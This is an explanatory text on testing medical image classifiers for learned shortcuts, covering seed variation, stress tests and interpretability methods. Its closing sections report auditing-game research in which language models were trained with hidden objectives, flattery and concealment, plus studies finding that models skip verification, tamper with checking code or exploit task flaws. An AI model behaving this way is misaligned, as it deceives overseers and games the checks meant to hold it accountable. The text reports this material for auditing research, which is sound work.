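With the hospital's original 900 agreeing and 100 conflict films, the margin is 6.2 points, and F would fail about half the time. A strict pass mark is therefore not very useful until the team collects enough conflict films.

The team also needs to set a minimum accuracy, because a model that is right only 60% of the time on every kind of film would meet any limit on the gap. The minimum should depend on how hard the films are. F scores 85% at the second hospital only because the images there are harder, so a fixed minimum of 90% would reject it. The team could instead require a score within a few points of a reference model's on the same films.

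## Choosing between models with equal accuracy

The same training procedure may return F or M depending only on its random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the order of the training films. A team that trains only once therefore gets one or the other by luck.

### Training the same model several times

To find out how much depends on luck, the team compares several copies:

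1. Train the same network on the same films several times, changing only the seed.
2. Confirm that the copies' held-out scores agree to within sampling error.
3. Run every stress test on every copy.
4. Compare the spread of scores on each stress test with the spread on the held-out test, allowing for sampling error in both.

If the copies differ widely on a stress test, the training procedure leaves that behaviour to chance, and some copies are better than others. If they all do equally badly, choosing among them won't help. A stress test for reliance on the surgeons' ink in the skin-cancer photographs would probably give this second result, because the ink was useful to every copy.

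Three training runs are too few to rule out the possibility that training sometimes produces a model like M. If one run in five produces such a model, three runs will include at least one 49% of the time, and ten runs will include at least one 89% of the time.

### The Google experiments

D'Amour and colleagues made this comparison in several fields in their 2020 study of underspecification (final version 2022). For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They also fine-tuned (further trained) 30 copies of BiT, a bigger network already trained on 300 million images, on ImageNet. They stress-tested the models on ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual positions. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

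| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much as on the held-out test. Each kind of damage has 50,000 test images, so sampling error at 20% accuracy is below 0.2 points and can't explain a spread of 2.4 points. The same copies varied little on ObjectNet, so chance in training can affect some behaviours much more than others. A copy's score on one stress test also poorly predicted its scores on the others.

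The medical experiments used ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs and ten that recognise skin conditions. The retinal networks' performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on held-out images. The skin networks had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy for patients of a given skin type varied from network to network. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe both sets as research models that the team had validated only on randomly held-out data. A supplier that already tests on images from new cameras would detect some of this variation.

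The language experiments came closer to testing for a learned shortcut. The researchers pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times, which gave 100 models per task. The tasks included working out whom a pronoun refers to and rating how similar two sentences are. For each model, the researchers measured the correlation between its treatment of male and female words and the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on the pronoun task and from about 0.3 to 0.7 on the similarity task, although the models had similar held-out scores. The same training procedure could therefore produce models that rely on gender to quite different degrees.

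Another 15 networks predicted acute kidney injury from health records. They differed in how much they relied on signs of hospital routine, such as the time of day when staff took measurements, rather than on the patient's physiology. Like the scanner mark, these signs may differ at another hospital, which may do its rounds at other hours.

### What later work adds

Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that one design is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this variation in the statistical test for comparing medical-imaging models, and uses simulations to measure how much stronger the evidence must then be. Suppose the accuracy of each of two designs has a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds. The difference between single runs of the two designs then has a standard deviation of √2, or about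 1.4, points. A lead of less than about 2.8 points (two standard deviations) could therefore be due to seeds alone, however large the test set. Averaging ten runs of each design reduces this margin to about 0.9 points. That is enough to pick a design, but the hospital will install a single copy, whose accuracy may differ from the average.

Large models are expensive to train ten times, so a team may vary only the fine-tuning seed, as with BiT. This can miss much of the variation. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) repeatedly retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks that detect tumours in tissue slides. The seed for the last layer made little difference, but accuracy at a new hospital varied noticeably between the ten networks. A team that buys a single pretrained network can't measure the variation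 between pretrained networks.

Copies can also be compared without a stress test. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, cites a method for computing which features each copy relies on and checking for disagreement between copies. For F and M, this comparison might point to the marked corner of the film even if nobody had listed the mark.

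### Does better held-out accuracy carry over?

Held-out accuracy can help in choosing a model, despite the results of the seed experiments. The strongest evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), for which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and scored each on held-out data and on shifted data. They plotted the two accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100% (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2). The points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models on a re-collected version of ImageNet, and for 98.4% between 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of data moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

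Accuracy still falls under such a shift, but predictably. In a simplified case with two classes, Miller and colleagues prove that the slope of the line is close to α/γ, where the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the scatter within them by γ. With a slope of 0.7, a model with 84% held-out accuracy would get 76% on the shifted data and one with 98% would get 92%, so the better model would stay ahead.

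The proof assumes that the rest of the shift goes in a random direction, unrelated to what the models have learned. If an adversary who knows the models picks the direction, the line can disappear. The assumption also fails in the case that matters most here, when a hospital replaces its scanner. The replacement isn't intended to fool M, but it changes exactly the feature that M uses.

Miller and colleagues themselves report exceptions. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from five hospitals, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a hospital that supplied no training data. The variation remained after they averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Heavily altering the training images reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

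Teney and colleagues found that accuracy under changed conditions can also fall as held-out accuracy rises. In most of their tissue networks, further training of the last layer slightly raised held-out accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They saw the same pattern, in varying strength, on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They argue that earlier studies missed it by comparing too narrow a set of models. The pattern disappeared from their own data when they kept only models trained for the same length of time and plotted all the pretrained networks together.

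Label errors can have the same effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. Models with higher accuracy on held-out data also did better on shifted data when few labels were wrong, but did worse when many were wrong and the networks had trained long enough to fit them. In a similar experiment on satellite images, stopping training earlier restored the positive relation between held-out and shifted accuracy.

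### How one pair of models can give every pattern

The hospital example can produce all three results. In terms of r (how often a model follows the mark), p (its accuracy in reading the lungs) and q (how often the mark is right),

accuracy = r × q + (1 − r) × p.

Relying on the mark therefore lowers accuracy only where q is below p, meaning that the mark is right less often than the model's reading of the lungs. F and M both have a p of 90%, but r is 0 for F and 0.6 for M.

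| How often the mark is right (training hospital → new hospital) | Model F | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| 90% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 66% |
| 95% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 93% → 66% |
| 95% → 92% | 90% → 90% | 93% → 91% |

In the first row, held-out accuracy doesn't help in choosing between the models, and in the second, the wrong model has the higher held-out accuracy. In the third, M is more accurate at both hospitals, so its accuracy appears to carry over from one to the other, even though M relies on the mark as much as before. A benchmark built from hospitals like those in the third row could not reveal the shortcut.

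*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most popular benchmarks have this problem. The researchers derive the conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on a cue and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so they consider those datasets unsuitable for testing robustness to shortcuts. Stanford HAI's account of this work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), repeats the advice to prefer benchmarks without the line and not to average results across datasets.

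The argument undermines the common inference that shortcuts must be harmless because better models keep doing better. It doesn't establish how often real shifts are harmful. If most new hospitals resemble the third row, held-out accuracy will usually pick the right model, and a team that tests only on benchmarks without the line will overestimate the risk.

Models with higher held-out accuracy can also do better on a shifted test set overall but worse on some of its cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models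 that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). Like discovered slices, such groups need to be checked again, in this case on models that were not used in the search.

The two sides of the dispute apply to different decisions a validation team makes. The line is good evidence for dropping a design that scores 75% when another scores 90%, since a design that far behind rarely does better on other data. It is little help in choosing among ten copies that score within a point of each other, because it predicts roughly the same accuracy for all of them. The team needs stress tests for that choice. It should also keep candidates that score slightly lower on the held-out test, including versions saved earlier in training, or it may discard F before the stress tests begin.

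### Estimating accuracy without labels

Stress tests require correct labels, but a new hospital may have thousands of films that no doctor has labelled for testing. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy from the unlabelled films alone.

One group of methods uses confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) sets a confidence cut-off so that the share of labelled validation cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate, 90% of validation cases exceed the cut-off. If only 80% of the films from the new hospital exceed it, the model's estimated accuracy there is 80%.

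The team can also use agreement between models to estimate accuracy at the new hospital. When models' accuracy there rises in a straight line with their held-out accuracy, the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the team can draw the agreement line from unlabelled films and use it to convert held-out accuracy into the estimate.

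In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy, on a scale from 1 (perfect) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly backwards). They counted a method as effective if it scored above 0.7. The table shows the results for three methods and, in the last column, how many of the ten were effective.

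| Test data | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially damaged photographs) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| NICO++ (unfamiliar backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 9 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from a new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 1 |
| CelebA (worst group) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
| CheXpert (worst group of chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

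The methods did well when the images looked different and badly when a cue no longer matched the label. Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence caused the poor results. Ordinary networks trained on CelebA learn to associate blond hair with women, so they tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence.

The benchmark's design partly explains some of the worst scores. COT compares the mix of labels that a model predicts on new data with the true mix in the validation data, and treats a large difference as a sign of low accuracy. The CelebA test group consists of blond men, while most people in the validation data are not blond. COT would therefore estimate lower accuracy for a perfect model, which would label everyone in the group blond, than for a model that always followed the gender cue and labeled nobody blond. Few hospitals will send a team films that all have the same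 diagnosis, so COT would probably do less badly in practice.

The problem with confidence does carry over to practice. At the first hospital, the mark and M's reading of the lungs are each right 90% of the time, so a well-calibrated M is 90% confident whichever it uses. The films at the second hospital have the same marks and look the same, so M is still 90% confident and its estimated accuracy is still 90%, but its true accuracy is 66%. The unlabelled films can't be used to correct the estimate, because only the link between mark and diagnosis has changed.

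Agreement fails in the same way if every copy relies on the mark. Two copies of M that follow it on the same 60% of films agree on all of those, and on 82% of the rest if their errors in reading the lungs are independent, so they agree on 93% of films at both hospitals. Agreement does drop if the pool includes F, because F and M agree on 82% of films at the first hospital but on only 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 82% = 63% at the second. The team can't tell from the drop which model is wrong, but it is a reason to get some films labelled.

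A small labelled sample is often the better choice. With 100 labelled films from the second hospital, M's score of about 66% would have a margin of error of 9 points, which is easily small enough to reject an estimate of 90%.

### Ten seeds and a second test

Suppose the hospital's developers train ten copies of the X-ray network. They score each on the 1,000 held-out films and on a working stress test of 100 other conflict films.

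| Seed | Held-out films | Working conflict films |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 36% |
| 2 | 89.4% | 71% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 52% |
| 4 | 89.7% | 88% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 44% |
| 6 | 88.9% | 63% |
| 7 | 90.1% | 84% |
| 8 | 91.0% | 39% |
| 9 | 89.5% | 58% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 75% |

The held-out scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, no more than sampling error would produce. The conflict scores have a standard deviation of 18 points, and sampling error would produce only about 5, so the copies do differ. A team that chose by held-out accuracy would pick seed 8, one of the copies that rely most on the mark, while a team that chose by the stress test would pick seed 4.

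The 88% is no longer a fair estimate of seed 4's accuracy, because the team chose seed 4 for that score and luck helps a copy come first. An independent validator therefore tests only seed 4 on a sealed set of 400 new conflict films. Seed 4 scores 84%, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. If the hospital had set a minimum of 80% in advance, seed 4 would pass narrowly.

The drop is small here because the true differences between copies are much larger than the differences due to chance. If all ten copies were equally good, one would still score highest by chance. Choosing it would gain the hospital nothing, and the hospital would need the second test to find that out.

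If the team ran all ten copies on the sealed films and picked the best, the sealed set would become another working set, and the team would need a third set. Even a single run reveals something about the sealed set if the developers learn which films the model got wrong.

The team has also chosen seed 4 for only one behaviour, and it may be among the worst copies on another stress test. The team should run the tests for every important cue before choosing, and reject any copy that falls below the minimum on any test, however good its average.

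Picking seed 4 also does not fix the training procedure. When the hospital retrains the network on new films next year, the new copy's reliance on the mark could fall anywhere in the same wide range, and reusing seed 4 will not help because the data will have changed. The developers can repeat the comparison at every retraining, or change the training data so that fewer runs learn to rely on the mark. They could check whether the change worked by training ten more copies and scoring them on new conflict films.

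## Inspecting the model's internals

The developers could compare the ten copies only because someone had listed the scanner mark and collected conflict films for it. If nobody had, they could still have examined how a network arrives at its answers and checked whether it uses anything that shouldn't matter to the diagnosis. The methods differ in what they compute and in how much the user has to suspect beforehand.

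### What each method computes

An attribution map scores each pixel by its contribution to one answer, and a validator sees it as a coloured overlay on the film. The simplest maps measure how much the answer would change if a pixel changed slightly. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the model's output score and divides it up backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share R to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions z:

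share of unit j = R × z_j / (sum of all z).

A unit with a share of 5 that received contributions of 6 and 4 passes back 3 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the output score. If M relies on the mark, most of that score should come from pixels in the corner of the film.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, show such maps for a network that classifies faces as smiling or not. They had added a watermark to every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling faces. On some photographs the map highlighted the watermark instead of the mouth. They caution that other maps from the same network can look sensible, because not every image contains the cue. If a model uses a cue in 5% of cases, a validator who opens 20 maps at random has a 36% chance of missing it.

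Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes relevance maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones. Like slice discovery, it groups images, but it does so by which parts of each image the model relied on. In one demonstration, half of the handwritten zeros were red and the rest of the digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for zeros it recognised by shape. A person still has to look at each cluster and decide whether its evidence is legitimate.

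Concept methods work on activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes for each film. To find the direction of the scanner mark, the developers collect marked and unmarked films with the same diagnosis and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's weights give the direction v. The sensitivity of the pneumonia score to the mark is then

(gradient of the score with respect to the activations) · v.

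The validator sees one number per concept, and a positive number means that more of the concept raises the model's score. Using films that all share one diagnosis keeps the direction from mixing the mark with pneumonia. Someone has to name each concept and supply examples of it.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a feature from the tested model's activations, and the result is the probe's accuracy.

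### A network can record a cue without using it

A probe might find the scanner mark in F's activations as easily as in M's, even though F's answers never depend on the mark.

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) probed networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The probe estimated patients' ages with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained specifically to predict age. The networks had therefore encoded some information about age. Their error rates also varied with age, but these results don't show that the encoded information caused the variation.

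If networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode it more strongly should also treat age groups more unequally. To test this, the Google team varied how strongly a network encoded age. They gave it a second output that predicted age and scaled the training signal from that output. A positive scale pushed the network to encode age, and a negative one pushed it to discard age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 scales with five random seeds each.

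The researchers repeated the experiment on data they had resampled to strengthen or remove the link between age and disease. In the table, a positive correlation means that stronger encoding went with more unequal error rates.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

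One comparison used networks from which a probe could recover patients' age about equally well. The networks' performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data, and by 47% after training on biased data. The probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether age affected the networks' answers.

In the data for a skin-condition model, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The network encoded age strongly, and its performance on acne varied with age. Changing how strongly it encoded age did not significantly change that variation, so Brown and colleagues considered other explanations, such as a condition looking different in some groups. However, the correlation between the age encoding and the variation in performance was 0.18, close to the 0.22 they treated as evidence of a shortcut in the original X-ray data. With about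 125 networks, chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the acne result is only weak evidence that there was no shortcut.

The hospital's developers could vary the encoding of the scanner mark in the same way and measure the gap between agreeing and conflicting cases. The test requires a recorded cue and many training runs. Its result describes the training procedure, so the hospital would still have to test the copy of the model it plans to install.

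Altering a trained model's activations can show that an internal change affects the output, but the model may not normally reach its answers that way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes experiments that added hidden pathways to language models and used an optimiser to find internal changes that would switch an answer. When the experimenters pushed the changes beyond their normal size, 39–63% of the successful switches on a gender task in Pythia models worked mainly through the added pathways, even when the optimiser had learned on the unmodified model.

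### Planting a shortcut to test the method

Nobody knows every shortcut a real model has learned, so nobody can say what share of them a method finds. Researchers can instead test the method on a planted shortcut, a cue they deliberately build into the training data, because they already know what the method should find.

1. **Plant.** Add a cue to the training images of one class, and keep a clean version of the data.
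2. **Confirm.** Check that the model trained on the altered data uses the cue and that the model trained on clean data does not.
3. **Run blind.** Give both kinds of model to people who don't know the cue or which models have it.
4. **Count.** Record how many planted shortcuts they find and how many sound models they wrongly accuse.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. To check whether a model relied on a cue, they took clean images that it had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. A model counted as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images changed to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. This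 check is an invariance test, so their trial of internal methods depended on a behavioural test.

A trial can also vary the strength of the cue. *Hide and Seek* (2026) plants a coloured block in 0% to 100% of training images, in steps of 10%, and trains a separate classifier at each rate. A good method's scores should rise as the classifiers depend more on the block.

Testers need to report detections and false alarms together, because a looser threshold raises both. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method that flags unusual reliance on either the image or the text in classifiers that take both as input. At a strict threshold, the method caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. At a looser threshold, it caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but also flagged 4.4% of sound cases on one dataset and 6.7% on the other.

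### When the user does not suspect the cue

Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar each attribution map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Two unrelated natural images score below 0.005 on this measure. For models that relied on the tag, maps of tagged hand X-rays scored 0.65 to 0.81, so someone who knew about the tag could confirm that the models relied on it.

The same maps also gave false alarms for sound models. On the dog photographs, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that ignored it, so a bright tag on the map was no evidence that the model used it as a shortcut. None of the map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinctive shape to highlight. The difference in field strength that the breast-scan networks wrongly relied on might be just as hard to see.

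When the researchers tested for the tag, stripes and blur by name, the concept method detected the tag and stripes but not the blur. It raised no false alarms on the normal models. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for normal and faulty models looked alike.

Two hundred people then rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely do not release) to 5 (definitely release). About half had trained a model before. The table gives median ratings for the faulty model.

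| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but only those given both concept scores and a warning leaned towards rejecting the model. A neutral rating of 3 would not be enough to stop a release. The participants were also judging an unfamiliar model, and a radiographer who saw a bright scanner mark might react more strongly.

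*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how widely the result applies. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and argues that some types may be effective. The later studies below partly support this, mostly with methods that combine evidence from many examples.

### The audio trial

In September 2026, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes tested a method that describes suspect cues in words (*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*). They paired each of five target sounds with a sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For each pair, they built one dataset in which every target clip contained the companion sound and another in which none did, with 500 clips per class.

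The method silences short stretches of an audio clip, records how the classifier's output changes, and keeps only the most influential tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A language model then finds descriptions that recur in one class but not in the others, and keeps those that at least three of the six support.

Removing the companion sound significantly lowered recall for four of the five classifiers trained with it. The table shows the method's results for each.

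| Target and companion | Recall with → without companion | Reported cue |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 94% → 87% | Laughter |
| Car and male speech | 90% → 77% | Male speech |
| Liquid and female speech | 85% → 58% | Speaking |
| Bird and wind | 89% → 71% | "Continuous sound" |
| Dog and clock | 79% → 80% | None |

The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, someone would have to listen to the clips to discover that the continuous sound was wind. The dog classifier had not learned to use the clock, and the method correctly did not list it as a shortcut.

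Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms on the six classifiers without a learned shortcut, but with so few classifiers, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39%. They also counted only mentions of the planted companion as false alarms. For the clean applause classifier, the method reported "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion", all of which a validator would have had to investigate. Many of the applause clips did contain crowds or music, so some of these reports may point to real cues that nobody planted.

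### Finding a shortcut and then correcting it

Delzer and Bender tested whether clustered maps could help with the next step, repairing the model. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions with different patterns of correlation. Each of those versions had 800 training and 200 validation images. Where the cue agreed with the label in 98% of images, the two disagreed in only 16 training images and four validation images. A network for detecting cancer in tissue scored 99% on validation images and 55% on a test set where the cue and label agreed in half the images.

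The researchers then applied five corrections to the same faulty networks. One retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, and another gives extra weight to the worst-performing group. Two use a concept direction, one by removing it from the activations and the other by penalising the network for responding to it. The last edits images until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

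The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of cue and label.

| Task and cue | Before | Retrain last layer | Weight worst group | Remove direction | Penalise direction | Add edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright squares, background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
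| Cancer in tissue, hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Adding edited images worked best in six of the nine dataset versions. Bender helped develop that method, and the comparison gave it an unusual advantage because its teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, which a hospital would not have. A radiologist could replace the teacher, but at the experiments' rate of four edits per image, they would have to review about 4,000 edits for 1,000 images.

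The other four corrections received the true cue labels in this comparison. When Delzer and Bender used labels from SpRAy's clusters instead, only five of the nine versions gave usable ones. Of 30 unsmiling faces assigned to the bold-watermark group, only a fifth belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by eye after much trial and error with the settings. They doubted that someone who didn't already know the cue could have repeated this.

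But the clusters did reveal cues the researchers had not planted. Some tissue images had a black bar across them, and all such images in the training sample showed healthy tissue. In the hair-colour data, the researchers were looking for gender, but faces often grouped by background colour. The method was bad at labelling a known cue but more useful for finding other possible shortcuts.

### Using the model's errors to find a cue

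Vitry and colleagues search for suspect concepts by examining a model's mistakes. If M misses a case of pneumonia because the mark is absent, a small change to its activations that would push it towards the right answer should make the film look marked to M. If the mark caused a false alarm, the correcting change should make the film look unmarked.

Their method breaks the activations for each class into about ten recurring patterns, such as water or feathers. It then calculates the corrective change for every misclassified image and checks which patterns switch on or off. A pattern's score is

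½ × (net share of missed cases in which it switches on + net share of false alarms in which it switches off).

Patterns that score above 0.55 are suspected shortcuts. On Waterbirds, these were mainly backgrounds. Suppressing them without retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random patterns gave 43.7%.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random suppression gave 45.4%, but with a standard error of 17.9 points, so the comparison is much less certain. The suspect patterns seemed to capture the length and shape of hair and only partly matched the gender labels, so a check limited to those labels might have missed them.

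Like slice discovery, the method needs model errors, so it could miss the shortcut if the available films included no conflict cases. Vitry and colleagues suggest using targeted stress tests or shifted data when a model makes few mistakes.

### Putting a whole test suite on trial

A team can run the same kind of trial on all its checks, from the data audit to the edited films. For the X-ray classifier, an organiser outside the test team could train 20 networks with planted shortcuts and 20 without. The cues should vary in kind and strength, and include a visible corner mark and a faint change in contrast across the film. If a network fails to learn its cue, the organiser groups it with the networks that have no planted shortcut, like the dog classifier in the audio trial. The organiser also writes down what counts as finding a cue before the testers start. The testers then follow their normal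 procedure on all 40 networks, within the usual time limit.

If the suite catches 16 of the 20 shortcuts, its true detection rate is probably between 58% and 92%. Suppose the true rate is 80%, the suite wrongly flags 10% of sound models, and one model in five has a shortcut. Of 100 models, the suite would flag 16 with shortcuts and eight sound ones, and four of the 76 that pass would have a shortcut.

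The team should score the suite as a whole as well as each test, because false alarms add up across tests as they do across slices. Recording which cues each test misses is just as useful, because a second test adds little if it misses the same cues as the first. For text models, the suite could include a search like UNMASK's. A high score would apply only to cues like the planted ones, and people tend to plant cues they can already imagine.

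### Auditing games for language models

Researchers use auditing games to test ways of inspecting language models. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators try to identify it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in a reward. In another exercise that year, questioning models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

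Human teams can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench* (2026), which also recounts the earlier exercises. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, covering 14 behaviours such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

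| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words the tester supplies | 51.6% |
| Internal steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They use a second language model to generate varied inputs, and versions without it did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that inspect internals raised success from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing.

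One planted behaviour closely resembles a learned shortcut. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and treats everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the model had to write users' messages itself, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

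Internal evidence did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can describe, showed features related to government and regulation, and the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs, up from one. With two of the tools that supply varied inputs, it succeeded in 15. In another case, the autoencoder showed directly relevant features about programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of the poor results to such failures by the agent, a fairly small model, and expect better agents to narrow the gap.

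It is hard to say how well these results carry over to habits a model picks up by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that scores vary with how researchers implant a behaviour, and that the benefit for naturally occurring behaviour is unclear. Narrow training may also leave unusually clear internal traces, which would make internal tools look better than they are. *Pando* (2026) studies something closer to learned shortcuts by planting hidden decision rules in models. Since plain questioning can often reveal the hidden rule, it counts only how much an internal method improves on predictions made from the model's answers alone.

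### Whether to look inside at all

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that understanding why a model behaves as it does could reveal faulty mechanisms that scores miss and predict failures before they occur. They say the explanations must be reproducible and falsifiable. The explanation "the model relies on the corner" meets this standard only if someone also predicts which answers will change when the corner changes.

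For a cue already on the list, developers only need to test that prediction. Erasing the mark from 100 films directly measures its effect on M's answers and takes far less work than training 125 networks. Concept directions and probes are least useful here because they also require someone to name the cue, and once it is named, the developers can edit the films instead.

The argument for internal methods is stronger when the list of suspected shortcuts may be incomplete. An invariance test for the scanner mark would not have revealed the black bar on the tissue images. Maps can also reveal a possible shortcut when the available data contain no conflict cases and the model makes almost no errors, conditions under which slices and error-based searches fail. The developers can then check each suspected shortcut by editing a few films.

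A hospital that buys its classifier may not have access to the activations. It can still cover parts of each film in turn, map which covered parts change the classifier's output, and show the maps to its radiographers. This is similar to the audio method, which silences parts of a clip.

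## Replaying real conversations through a new language model

An X-ray classifier does one job, so a hospital can list most of what will vary in use. But people ask a language model for almost anything, from help debugging code to advice on a divorce, so no team could write a test for every request. Training with rewards can also teach a model habits nobody wanted, such as OpenAI's goblins or the flattery that led the company to withdraw a 2025 update to ChatGPT.

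Some of these habits amount to cheating. Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that offered improper shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that checks the work. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found that every frontier model tested exploited flaws in how its task was specified, and that using rewards to train models to reason substantially raised the rate.

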